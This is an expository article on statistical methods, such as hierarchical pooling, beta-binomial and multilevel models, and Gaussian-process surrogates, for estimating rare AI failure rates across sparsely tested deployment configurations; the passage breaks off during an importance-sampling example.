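# Hierarchical pooling of AI failure rates across sparsely tested deployment configurations

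## The problem: more configurations than tests

Hierarchical pooling estimates many related rates together. For example, an analyst estimating the death rate at a small hospital could use that hospital's few cases alone, or could also consider the death rate across hospitals. Pooling provides a mathematical way to combine the two. It is standard in the natural and social sciences but still rare in AI evaluation, as *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* observes.

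A company that builds on a language model seldom uses the bare model. It writes an operator prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user input, and connects tools such as a web browser or a payment system. It may add retrieval (a search step that gives the model documents) and a memory that lasts between conversations, and it may use a fine-tuned version of the model, which has had extra training on special data. All of this runs inside a scaffold, the software that manages the model's steps and tool calls. One particular set of these choices is a configuration. The parts of a configuration interact. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested 20 pairings of scaffold and model and found that safety depended on the pairing rather than on either part alone.

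The failure rate is the probability that one run in a given configuration ends in a specified failure, such as leaking a customer's records. It has to be a probability because identical runs can end differently. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) repeated fixed prompts at fixed settings and still recorded failures about 5.5% of the time at temperature zero, the setting that removes most of the deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the rate depends on how testers try to provoke the failure, how they score it and how they sample, as well as on the model. A failure rate is therefore meaningful only for a fixed stream of requests and a fixed rule about what counts as failing.

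### A grid of 3,200 cells

Suppose a provider supports 10 operator prompts, 8 sets of tools, 4 retrieval settings, 2 memory settings and 5 fine-tunes. Customers can combine them freely, so there are 10 × 8 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 3,200 configurations. Each configuration is a cell in a grid, with a number of test runs (possibly zero), a number of observed failures, and a true failure rate that nobody can observe directly.

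This is a small grid. A choice among three scaffolds would triple it to 9,600 cells, and real operators write far more than ten prompts. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test bed of 15 mobile apps for agents that operate a screen. The test bed varies the stored data, the visual theme and the starting state, with about ten versions of each. Combined with some 4,300 task instances, these give more than 3.2 million distinct configurations. They are states of the test environment rather than ways of deploying the agent, but their number multiplies in the same way. The paper also distinguishes how reliably an agent handles one situation from how well it performs across situations, which a single score combines. Thousands of runs in one cell measure only the first.

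### What direct testing can say

If one cell is run 20 times without a failure, its raw failure rate is 0 out of 20, but that is no reason to believe the true rate is zero. The usual textbook interval for a proportion doesn't help, because it has zero width when there are no failures, as D'Oro and colleagues note.

A better method is to ask how high the true rate could be before 20 clean runs became a surprise. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 20 clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^20. The chance of seeing at least one failure is one minus that. Set it at 95% and solve:

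0.95 = 1 − (1 − p)^20, so (1 − p)^20 = 0.05, and p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

If a cell has 20 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 13.9%. A cell that fails one time in eight could also produce 20 clean runs. The 95% describes the procedure, in that an evaluator who always computes bounds this way will place them below the true rate at most one time in twenty. The range from zero to the bound is a confidence interval.

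For larger numbers of runs, the rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n after n clean runs. Drug-safety reviewers use it for side effects that no trial participant suffered, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that it applies to subgroups such as age bands. Direct testing treats each cell like such a subgroup, so only the runs in that cell count towards its bound.

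| Clean runs per cell | 95% upper bound on the cell's failure rate | Runs needed for all 3,200 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 63.2% | 9,600 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 64,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 956,800 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 9.6 million |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 95.9 million |

A bound of 1 in 10,000 thus requires about 30,000 clean runs per cell, or about 96 million for the grid. The largest of the eight safety test suites that Kaur audited has only 2,100 prompts. A model that fails once in 10,000 runs would get through that suite without a failure 81% of the time. Looser bounds require fewer runs, but still many. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying programs that learned by trial and error, works through a target of 5% at 90% confidence, which takes about 45 clean episodes per cell, or 144,000 for 3,200 cells.

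These figures are optimistic because they assume independent runs. Test prompts usually come in families of paraphrases, and a model that handles one member of a family well tends to handle the others well. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. Twenty runs then provide about as much information as ten or eleven independent runs, and the bound rises from 13.9% to about 25%.

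Most developers could not afford to test the whole grid. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) reports that a single task in some benchmarks for AI agents uses hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. Even at ten cents a run, the 96 million runs would cost $9.6 million, and they would have to be repeated for each new version of the model. Pilditch's software reduces the number of runs by ending testing once an estimate is precise enough. It saved between 59% and 84% of the planned runs on pass/fail tasks, but even an 84% saving would leave about 15 million runs for the grid. Those savings were also for much coarser estimates, with an interval five percentage points wide, which is too wide to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from zero.

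Recent sampling methods reduce the effort needed to measure a very rare failure within one configuration. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from physics to sample more from partial responses that seem to be heading towards failure. ALE, from *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026), makes a failure artificially common, measures how often it occurs, and extrapolates back to the original rate. With about 1,000 labelled runs per batch, its estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate for 37 of 41 targets. Both methods estimate a rate for particular prompts, but leave open how to apply it to another configuration.

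### Three ways to treat the other cells

If an evaluator cannot test every cell thoroughly, the only other information about a cell comes from its neighbours. The evaluator has three options, which a case study for Stan, a programming language for statistical models, describes by what each assumes.

The no-pooling approach estimates each cell's failure rate from that cell's runs alone, which assumes that the cells are unrelated. A cell with few runs gets a nearly useless interval, and a cell with no runs gets no estimate. The assumption is hard to believe, because two cells that differ only in their memory setting share a model, a prompt and a set of tools. A thousand runs without a failure in one are surely evidence about the failure rate in the other.

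Complete pooling, at the opposite extreme, assumes that all cells have the same failure rate, so the evaluator combines every run into one sample. If each of the 3,200 cells had 20 clean runs, the sample would contain 64,000 runs, and the upper bound would fall to about 1 in 21,000. But this is a bound on the grid's average. If one cell fails 10% of the time and the other 3,199 never fail, the average rate is 1 in 32,000, which is below the bound. The bad cell still has a 12% chance of passing all 20 of its runs.

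Averages like this already inform decisions about releasing models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a newer OpenAI model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations, and used the share of bad replies to forecast how often that model would misbehave in real use. Over 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates correlated well, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But each forecast is one rate for a whole mixture of uses, and the team left out traffic from the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and the coding product Codex, where customers are likely to bring their own prompts and tools. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21 (a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 against an actual 35.2), and most of it seems to have come from differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

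Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. It treats the cells as different but related, and uses the data to estimate how alike they are. In the usual formulation, each cell's rate is a draw from a population of rates, and the test results are used to estimate both the individual rates and the shape of the population. Pilditch describes the effect for AI test items, where estimates for items with few observations move towards the population's average and estimates for items with many stay close to their own data. Statisticians call this movement shrinkage. Models that use partial pooling are called multilevel, or hierarchical, models.

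The simplest version assumes exchangeability, which means that before seeing any results, the evaluator has no reason to think one cell is more likely to be bad than another. This can be false in a real grid. If one of the five fine-tunes weakened the model's training to refuse harmful requests, the evaluator has reason to expect more failures in its 640 cells and should account for that in the statistical model.

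Partial pooling is usually Bayesian. It starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over a cell's possible failure rates before anyone looks at that cell's results. Updating the prior with those results gives the posterior. A credible interval is a range that holds a stated share of the posterior, say 95%; if the model and the prior are right, the true rate lies in that range with 95% probability. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends this format for AI test results in general and advises evaluators to report a difference only when two intervals do not overlap.

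The credible interval for the cell with 20 clean runs depends heavily on the prior. An evaluator who starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible ends with a 95% interval from zero to 13.3%, almost the same as the direct bound. If the other cells instead point to a typical rate of 1%, and the evaluator gives this evidence the weight of 100 imaginary runs with one failure, the interval shrinks to between zero and 2.5%. With no runs in the cell at all, the upper limit would have been 3.0%, so nearly all of the apparent precision comes from the neighbours rather than the cell's own 20 tests.

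### Three questions for the evidence

Whether that precision is real depends on empirical facts about AI configurations. The first question is whether pooled estimates are accurate for cells with few or no tests. Kaur points out that clean results on one distribution of inputs place no upper limit on the harm rate under another, unless some assumption links the two. Partial pooling is such an assumption, and it can be wrong. One check is to compare coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, with the share that should. Pilditch warns that shrinkage can make intervals miss the true value more often than they should when samples are small or true rates are close to 0 or 1, and most safety failures have rates close to 0.

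A further question is whether pooling controls false alarms reliably enough to replace the usual corrections for multiple comparisons when an evaluator inspects thousands of cells at once. Suppose every cell in the grid had a true failure rate of exactly 1%. With 20 runs each, about 54 of the 3,200 cells would show two or more failures by chance, and about three would show at least three, a raw rate of 15% or higher. A team that investigated the worst-looking cells would be studying cells no worse than the rest. Shrinkage pulls such chance results back towards the average.

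The same pull raises the third question, whether pooling hides cells that really are bad. Suppose a cell in the grid has a true failure rate of 10% and shows the expected two failures in 20 runs. Adding the 100 imaginary runs and their one failure gives a pooled estimate of 3 in 120, or 2.5%, a quarter of the true rate. An overall accuracy score can miss this problem, because underestimates and overestimates have different consequences. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods for estimating very rare outputs and found that the best method changed when underestimates were penalised more heavily than overestimates.

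## How a multilevel model estimates a thin or empty cell

Partial pooling adds imaginary runs to a cell's own results. These runs represent a probability distribution of failure rates across the whole grid. The simplest such model for pass/fail tests is the beta-binomial.

### One cell and its population

The beta-binomial model has two layers. Each cell's failure rate p is a draw from a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. Given p, the cell's runs fail independently of one another. A little algebra turns this into an estimate for a cell with y failures in n runs:

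- Before testing, the plausibility of a rate p is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). The mean of this curve is a/(a + b).
- If the rate is p, the probability of y failures in n runs is proportional to p^y × (1 − p)^(n − y).
- Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which gives p^(a + y − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + n − y − 1).

The product is another beta curve, Beta(a + y, b + n − y), and its mean is the pooled estimate:

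estimate = (a + y) / (a + b + n)

The population thus counts as a imaginary failures and b imaginary passes, and the prior sample size is a + b. (Stan's case study counts a − 1 and b − 1 instead, so that a flat curve is worth no data. The difference is two runs, which hardly matters when a + b is in the hundreds.) The same formula can be written as a weighted average of the cell's raw rate and the population mean:

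estimate = w × (y/n) + (1 − w) × a/(a + b), where w = n/(n + a + b)

Suppose the population is Beta(1, 499). Its mean is 1/500, or 0.2%, and its prior sample size is 500.

| Runs | Failures | Raw rate | Weight on the cell's own data | Pooled estimate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0% | 0.20% | 0.60% |
| 50 | 0 | 0% | 9% | 0.18% | 0.54% |
| 50 | 2 | 4% | 9% | 0.55% | 1.1% |
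| 5,000 | 200 | 4% | 91% | 3.7% | 4.1% |

Fifty runs without a failure barely change the estimate, because the neighbouring cells contribute a prior with the weight of 500 runs. Without the neighbours, those 50 runs would support an upper bound on the failure rate no lower than 5.8%.

The cell with two failures has a raw rate of 4%, twenty times the population mean, but its estimate is 0.55%. Under Beta(1, 499), only about one cell in 700 million has a true rate of 4% or more, so the model treats most of the excess as chance. The estimate would shrink less toward the mean if the population distribution had a heavier tail. After 5,000 runs at the same raw rate, the cell's own data would outweigh the population distribution, and the estimate would be close to 4%.

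AI evaluators have chosen very different prior sample sizes. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) predicts how often an AI system will succeed on a benchmark from a few observed results. It takes the prior mean from public scores but fixes the prior sample size at two, so that a few observations can override the prior. With that prior, two failures in 50 runs would give an estimated failure rate of 3.9% instead of 0.55%.

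Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a strong prior in a simulated comparison of two models. The better model had a true accuracy of 52.5% but by chance scored 57.5% on a 200-question task. A prior equivalent to about 4,000 questions pulled the estimate down to roughly 52.7%, and the analysis correctly identified the better model, which a resampling method could not do. But the priors were already centred on 52.5% for that model and 50% for the other, so the analysts had built much of the result into the priors.

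The prior sample size, a + b, also determines how much the true rates vary between cells. Their variance is m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1), where m is the population mean. For Beta(1, 499), this gives a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. When a + b is very large, all cells have nearly the same true rate, which is complete pooling.

### Splitting a configuration into its parts

The beta-binomial model gives every untested cell the same 0.2%, even though evaluators know a good deal about these cells. Each one consists of a prompt, a tool set and other parts that also occur in tested cells. A logistic multilevel model uses this by giving each part its own effect:

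log-odds of failure = baseline + prompt + tool set + retrieval + memory + fine-tune + interactions

The log-odds of a rate p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The model adds effects on this scale because any sum converts back to a rate between 0 and 1. A rate of 0.2% has log-odds of −6.21. An effect of +1 multiplies the odds of failure by 2.7, so a fine-tune with that effect would raise a typical cell's failure rate from 0.2% to 0.54%.

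The model now applies partial pooling to the parts. It treats the ten prompt effects as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation estimated from the data. Each of the other kinds of part, such as tool sets, has its own standard deviation. Statisticians call these crossed random effects because any prompt can occur with any tool set. The grid of 3,200 cells has 10 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 5 = 29 such effects. Each prompt occurs in 320 cells, so a test in any of them is evidence about that prompt.

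If the effects of the parts simply added up, a baseline and 29 numbers would describe the whole grid. To allow for departures from this, the model includes an interaction term for each of the 316 possible pairs of parts from different categories, such as one prompt with one tool set, and a term for each cell that covers whatever the pairs leave out. Most of these terms have little or no data, so the model cannot estimate them one by one. It can estimate their typical size, which becomes part of the uncertainty about any untested cell.

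*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) models AI evaluation this way, with random effects for test items, prompt variants and several kinds of pair. It counts different agent scaffolds as prompt variants.

The effect of leaving out the interactions depends on the type of data. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) fits a main-effects-only model to numerical scores. The interactions end up in the residual, the leftover variation, which the paper warns against reading as pure noise between repeated runs. A pass/fail model has no adjustable residual, because the failure rate alone fixes how much runs vary. Omitting the interactions therefore means assuming they are zero, which makes the intervals for untested cells too narrow.

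Including interactions makes the model harder to fit. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) used a logistic model with scaffold-by-model interactions to analyse agents' success on a benchmark. Even with 5,940 attempts at 132 tasks, the fit failed the software's strict test for a stable solution, though the remaining error was small enough for the researchers to use the results.

### An untested combination and an unseen part

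A cell can be empty because nobody has tested its prompt with its tool set, though both have been tested in other combinations. It can also be empty because the tool set is new and has never been tested. A multilevel model can predict the failure rate in both cases, but the prediction should be much less certain when the tool set is new.

*Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling* (Gelman, 2004) illustrates a similar distinction with data on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, from 919 houses in 85 Minnesota counties. The model can use a county's estimated radon level to predict the level in a new house there. For a house in a new county, it can use only the distribution of levels across counties and a measurement of uranium in the local soil.

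Gelman tested both kinds of prediction by leaving data out. For single houses, the typical error on a logarithmic scale was 0.79 with partial pooling, 0.84 with complete pooling and 0.86 with no pooling. When he left out whole counties, partial pooling predicted their averages with an error of 0.40, compared with 0.50 for complete pooling, and the model without pooling could not predict them.

The width of such a prediction is a sum of variances. Take a cell with a central estimate of 0.2%, and suppose (the figures are only for illustration) that:

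- the estimated effects of its tested parts have a combined standard error of 0.3 on the log-odds scale;
- its interaction terms have a combined standard deviation of 0.5;
- tool sets differ from one another with a standard deviation of 1.0.

For an untested combination of tested parts, the standard deviation of the prediction is √(0.3² + 0.5²) = 0.58, which puts the 95% upper limit at 0.52%. For a cell with a new tool set, the standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.5² + 1.0²) = 1.16, and the limit rises to 1.3%.

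More testing of other cells would reduce the 0.3 but not the rest. Even with unlimited data on every part, the limit for the untested combination would be 0.45%, because only runs in that cell can show how its parts interact. Similarly, the 1.0 remains until someone tests the new tool set.

The prediction for a new tool set also assumes that it resembles the old ones. If the eight tested sets can only read data and the new one can send payments, the differences among the eight are a poor basis for predicting its failure rate. A relevant measurement can help, as soil uranium does for a new county, but only if the tested tool sets differ on that measurement.

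An evaluator can avoid this assumption by treating a factor as fixed, which means estimating the effects of the levels in the study without treating them as a sample from a larger population. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* treats models as fixed because evaluators usually choose them deliberately.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, measures the effect of the choice using simulated ratings by three language models. Treating the three models as fixed raised a reliability coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98, but the higher figure applies only to those three. Similarly, an evaluator who treats tool sets as fixed gets narrower intervals for the existing sets but has no basis for predicting the failure rate with a new one.

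### Estimating how much cells differ

The discussion so far has treated the between-cell spread as known. In practice, it must be estimated from the test results, which contain little information about it when failures are rare.

Repeat failures in the same cell show how much failure rates vary between cells. If one run in a cell fails, Beta(1, 499) gives the next run in that cell a 2/501 chance of failing, or about 0.4%. That is about twice the average of 0.2%, because a cell that has failed once is more likely to have a high failure rate. If all cells had the same rate, the chance would stay at 0.2%. Failures that cluster in certain cells therefore indicate a large spread in rates. A beta-binomial model can estimate the average failure rate from one run per cell, but not the spread, because such a test plan can't detect clustering.

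Suppose an evaluator does 50 runs in each of 320 cells, a tenth of the grid. At an average failure rate of 0.2%, the 16,000 runs should produce about 32 failures. The table compares three populations with that average. The third, Beta(0.1, 49.9), has a prior sample size of 50 and consists mostly of cells that almost never fail, with a few that fail much more often.

| Population | Clean cells | Cells with one failure | Cells with two or more |
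|---|---|---|---|
| Every cell at exactly 0.2% | 289.5 | 29.0 | 1.5 |
| Beta(1, 499) | 290.9 | 26.5 | 2.6 |
| Beta(0.1, 49.9) | 298.4 | 15.1 | 6.5 |

The first two populations differ by only one to three cells in each column. Chance alone produces larger differences than that, so 16,000 runs are not enough to tell them apart reliably. The third is easier to recognise, but much of the evidence still comes from a handful of cells.

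The usual way to fit the population is to choose the a and b that make the observed counts most probable. With B standing for the beta function, which scales a beta curve so that its total probability is one, the probability of y failures in n runs is

C(n, y) × B(a + y, b + n − y) / B(a, b)

where C(n, y) is the number of ways to place y failures among n runs. Multiplying this over all cells gives the quantity to maximise. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, use this method for AI tests and apply it to prompts as well as to tasks. An untested cell contributes a factor of one to the product. The fitted population can say something about that cell, but the cell says nothing about the population.

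A simpler method estimates the variance between cells by taking the variance of the raw rates and subtracting the part that run-to-run noise explains. With 50 runs per cell and a Beta(1, 499) population, the noise variance is ten times the variance between cells, so the estimate is a small difference between two much larger, uncertain numbers. The result can be negative, in which case evaluators usually set it to zero, and partial pooling becomes complete pooling.

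The logistic model has to estimate a separate spread for each kind of part, which is hard when a kind has few levels. The grid has only two memory settings, four retrieval settings and five fine-tunes. In Kishore's simulation, 7,200 ratings gave a 95% interval of 0.016 to 0.996 for the variance between four prompts, and 0.020 to 4.136 for the variance between three models. More runs would not have narrowed these intervals much, because the uncertainty comes from having only three or four levels. Kishore recommends six to ten prompt wordings.

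Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2013) report in *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models* that, with few groups, software that looks for the single best-fitting value often estimates the spread between groups as exactly zero. They propose a small penalty that moves such an estimate about one standard error away from zero, which is still consistent with the data but doesn't imply that the groups are identical.

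The alternative is to give the spread its own prior, but the choice of prior then affects the estimates. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) compared several priors on test-coaching results from eight schools. A flat prior on the between-school standard deviation gave sensible results. The inverse-gamma, a popular prior that was meant to be neutral, has a sharp peak near zero and produced a smaller spread and more shrinkage.

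With only three schools, the flat prior failed in the opposite direction, allowing implausibly large spreads and therefore too little shrinkage. Gelman's remedy was a prior that gradually discounts them. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, reports a later preference for a half-normal prior, which discounts large values more strongly. With two groups, such as the two memory settings, the flat prior doesn't produce a valid posterior.

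These problems are worse when failures are rare. The 32 failures in the example average about three per prompt. A count of three has a relative error of nearly 60%, so one prompt could easily show twice as many failures as another even if both have the same true rate.

### Why reruns are not new configurations

Rerunning a tested cell is often easier than setting up a new one, but repeated runs of the same cell are not independent evidence about the grid. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how treating them as independent understates the standard error. They simulated 20 tasks, drew each task's success rate at random between 0 and 1, and simulated 20 attempts at each. The average success rate was 0.4825. Its standard error was 0.073 when they accounted for having only 20 tasks, almost three times the 0.025 they got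 by treating the 400 attempts as 400 independent tasks.

Their formula separates the two sources of error. For M tasks with N attempts each, the variance of the average is

τ²/M + q/(NM)

where τ² is the variance of the true rates between tasks, and q is the average variance of a single attempt within a task. Extra attempts reduce only the second term. In this example τ² is 1/12, so the standard error could not fall below about 0.065 however often the agent repeated the same 20 tasks.

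The larger error applies to a claim about tasks in general. For a claim about these 20 tasks alone, only the second term matters, and the standard error is 0.020. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, draws the same distinction between accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. It recommends that evaluators state which one they are estimating.

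If failure rates across cells follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, the two terms are equal when N, the number of runs per cell, equals the prior sample size, a + b. With more runs than that, differences between cells are the larger source of error. In the 20-task example, rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which is Beta(1, 1), so the threshold is two runs per cell. For Beta(1, 499) it is 500, so reruns remain useful for much longer when failures are rare and cells are similar.

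More runs per cell can't replace new cells. If the cells' failure rates follow a Beta(1, 499) distribution and the evaluator does 50 runs in each of 320 cells, the standard error of the average failure rate is 0.037 percentage points. If the same 16,000 runs are split among 16 cells, with 1,000 in each, it is 0.061 percentage points. An analysis that ignores the cells would report 0.035 in both cases.

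Kishore found the same pattern in ratings. Running one prompt on one model five times raised the reliability coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

### Empirical Bayes and full Bayes

The simplest approach, empirical Bayes, treats the best-fitting a and b as known and computes each cell's estimate from them. Full Bayes also puts a prior on a and b, called a hyperprior, and averages the results over all plausible pairs, giving more weight to pairs that fit the data better. Longjohn and colleagues use full Bayes in their main analysis, with a broad distribution for each of a and b.

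The two approaches often give similar estimates. The AM207 course notes apply both to tumour counts from rat experiments, and both shrink the estimates for small experiments towards the rest. But empirical Bayes does not account for error in the fitted population. This matters most when estimating how bad an untested cell could be, which a safety evaluator is likely to want to know.

Suppose the results are equally compatible with two population distributions of failure rates, Beta(1, 499) and Beta(0.1, 49.9). Both have a mean of 0.2%, so both give an untested cell the same estimate. But the share of cells that fail more than 2% of the time is about one in 24,000 under the first and one in 41 under the second. An empirical Bayes analysis that uses only the first would give one in 24,000, while a full Bayesian analysis that weights the two equally would give about one in 80.

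### When no cell has failed

Safety tests often produce no failures. If all 16,000 runs in the 320 cells finish without a failure, the population that makes this result most probable is one in which nothing ever fails. Empirical Bayes then estimates a rate of zero for every cell, tested or not, with an interval of zero width. The intervals that Tironi and colleagues derive don't apply here, because they are valid only when the best fit is not at the edge of the range of possible values.

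Full Bayes avoids the absurd answer, but it needs a prior to supply the missing information. With a flat prior on the population mean, the 95% upper limit on the mean is 0.020% if the prior sample size is 500 and 0.027% if it is 50. The clean runs therefore constrain the grid's average whichever prior sample size is right.

The estimate for a single untested cell depends heavily on the prior sample size. With a value of 500, the chance that such a cell fails more than 2% of the time is one in several million. With 50, it is about one in 1,000. The data barely distinguish between these values, since results with no failures are only 1.4 times as probable under 50 as under 500. The several-thousandfold difference therefore comes almost entirely from the hyperprior.

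Even the limit on the average depends on the flat prior. Clean results fit a mean of one in a million and a mean of one in a billion almost equally well. So an analyst who spread the prior evenly over the log-odds, down to very small rates, would report a much lower average from the same runs.

An evaluator who keeps the default settings can make this choice without noticing. The hyperprior in Stan's case study, whose main example is baseball batting averages, assigns a probability of about one in 11,000 to a prior sample size above 500. If no cell in a safety grid had a failure, this hyperprior would nearly rule out a population whose failure rates vary as little as they do under Beta(1, 499), and the test results would do little to correct it. An evaluator with no observed failures can at least recompute the chance of a bad cell under several prior sample sizes and publish the range of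 results.

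## Surrogate models, and using real runs to correct them

A multilevel model identifies the parts of a configuration only by name, so it treats a new tool set as a random draw even if the set is a copy of an existing one with one tool removed. A surrogate model can use that resemblance because it predicts the failure rate from measurable features of the configuration, such as the number of tools or the wording of the operator prompt. Surrogates need little compute, and engineers use them in place of computationally intensive simulations, so much of the evidence about them comes from studies of mechanical parts such as beams and shafts.

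### How a Gaussian process predicts a failure rate

A Gaussian process is a surrogate that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. It is built on a kernel, a function that sets how strongly the failure rates of two configurations are correlated, given the distance between their features. A common choice is

correlation = exp(−d²/2)

where d is the distance divided by a length scale, which analysts usually estimate from the test results.

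Suppose log-odds of failure across the grid have a mean of −6.21 (a rate of 0.2%) and a standard deviation of 1. Testers have run one cell so often that they know its failure rate is 2%, which is −3.89 in log-odds. For an untested cell whose correlation with it is r, the prediction is

mean = −6.21 + r × (−3.89 + 6.21)

standard deviation = √(1 − r²)

| Distance from the tested cell | Correlation | Predicted failure rate | Standard deviation (log-odds) | 95% upper limit |
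|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.0% | 0 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.5% | 0.47 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.81% | 0.80 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.27% | 0.99 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.21% | 1.00 | 1.1% |

Close to the tested cell, the prediction is near 2%. Further away, it returns to the grid's average, and the uncertainty grows until the tested cell makes no difference.

With many tested cells, the formulas become

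mean = m + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m)

variance = s² − kᵀK⁻¹k

Here y lists the log-odds observed in the tested cells, and m and s² are the mean and variance across the grid. The list k holds the covariances between the new cell and each tested cell, and the table K holds those among the tested cells. The inverse of K prevents double counting, so two nearly identical tested cells count for little more than one. The observed log-odds are not finite in a cell with no failures, so for pass/fail tests analysts usually treat the true log-odds as unknown and model the failure counts with a binomial distribution.

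Once the analyst has fixed the kernel, the uncertainty about a new cell depends on where the tests were run and not on their results y, which do not appear in the variance formula. A surprising result in a nearby cell changes the prediction but does not widen the interval.

### Shared labels and measured similarity

The logistic multilevel model is a Gaussian process with a particular kernel. If the effects of the parts add up, the covariance between two cells is the sum of the variances of the parts they share. Two different prompts therefore add nothing to the covariance, whether they differ by a comma or are in different languages. A surrogate uses a measured distance instead of this all-or-nothing rule.

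The gain is largest for an untested part. In the earlier example, a new tool set contributed a standard deviation of 1.0, and the cell's 95% upper limit was 1.3%. If the new set lies half a length scale from a thoroughly tested set with an average failure rate, its contribution falls to 0.47 and the limit to 0.68%. But nobody has run the new set, so this improvement depends on the kernel's measure of distance. For example, a distance based on the number of tools would miss the difference between reading data and sending payments.

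Labels also work when nobody knows the cause of a failure, because a prompt's failures raise its estimated effect even if no feature captures the reason for them. An analyst should probably include both label and feature terms in one model.

### When the configurations are text

Operator prompts have no obvious coordinates, so they are usually represented by embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *ProEval* (2026) applies a Gaussian process to embeddings of test inputs to predict the difficulty of unevaluated inputs.

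This works only if texts with similar embeddings also have similar failure rates, and the evidence for that is mixed. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) measured how well closeness between embeddings tracks the difficulty ratings supplied with two question sets. Depending on the embedding, the correlation was 0.13 to 0.25 for GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and 0.31 to 0.51 for Omni-MATH (maths competition problems). Even at 0.51, one question's rating accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in its neighbour's.

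Instruction prompts show a similar pattern. *Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (2024) found that similar prompts for a sarcasm task tended to perform alike, but slight changes in wording could shift performance a lot. *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (2024) plotted 250 prompts for a maths benchmark and found no clear relation between closeness in the raw embedding and error rate. With a kernel trained on the prompts' results, closeness did correspond to similar error rates, but only on the prompts used for training, which the paper calls unsurprising.

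Failures can also depend on a detail that hardly affects a text's meaning. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school maths problems by changing names and numbers. In a juggling problem, about 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b-low occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. An embedding would probably place those versions very close to versions with other fractions.

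A Gaussian process can be badly wrong in such a case. Suppose testers have measured a rate of 0.2% for one prompt, and an untested prompt lies half a length scale away. The 95% upper limit for the untested prompt is 0.43%. If the changed detail raises its true rate to 10%, that rate is 8.5 standard deviations above the prediction. Kim and colleagues could see the pattern because they had recorded the fraction as a separate variable. An evaluator can do the same for any detail of a prompt that they think to record.

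### Importance sampling

When a surrogate might be wrong, an evaluator can use it to choose where to test and base the estimate on real runs. Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Local and Global Surrogates for Failure Probability Estimation*, warn that poorly distributed samples can bias a surrogate's estimate. They describe an older method that runs the real system only where the surrogate's prediction is close to the boundary between passing and failing, and accepts the prediction everywhere else. This method requires a surrogate that is never far wrong, because it has no real runs to detect large errors away from the boundary.

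Importance sampling avoids this by giving every configuration some chance of a test. It runs suspicious configurations more often than they occur in real use, then reduces the weight of their failures to compensate:

estimate = (1/M) × Σ fᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here M is the number of runs, and fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. Configuration x accounts for a share p(x) of real use and a share q(x) of test runs.

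Suppose customers use all 3,200 cells equally, and a surrogate predicts that the 640 cells that share one fine-tune are the most dangerous. The evaluator gives those cells half of 10,000 runs instead of a fifth, which is their share of use. Each failure in those cells then has a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and each failure elsewhere has 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

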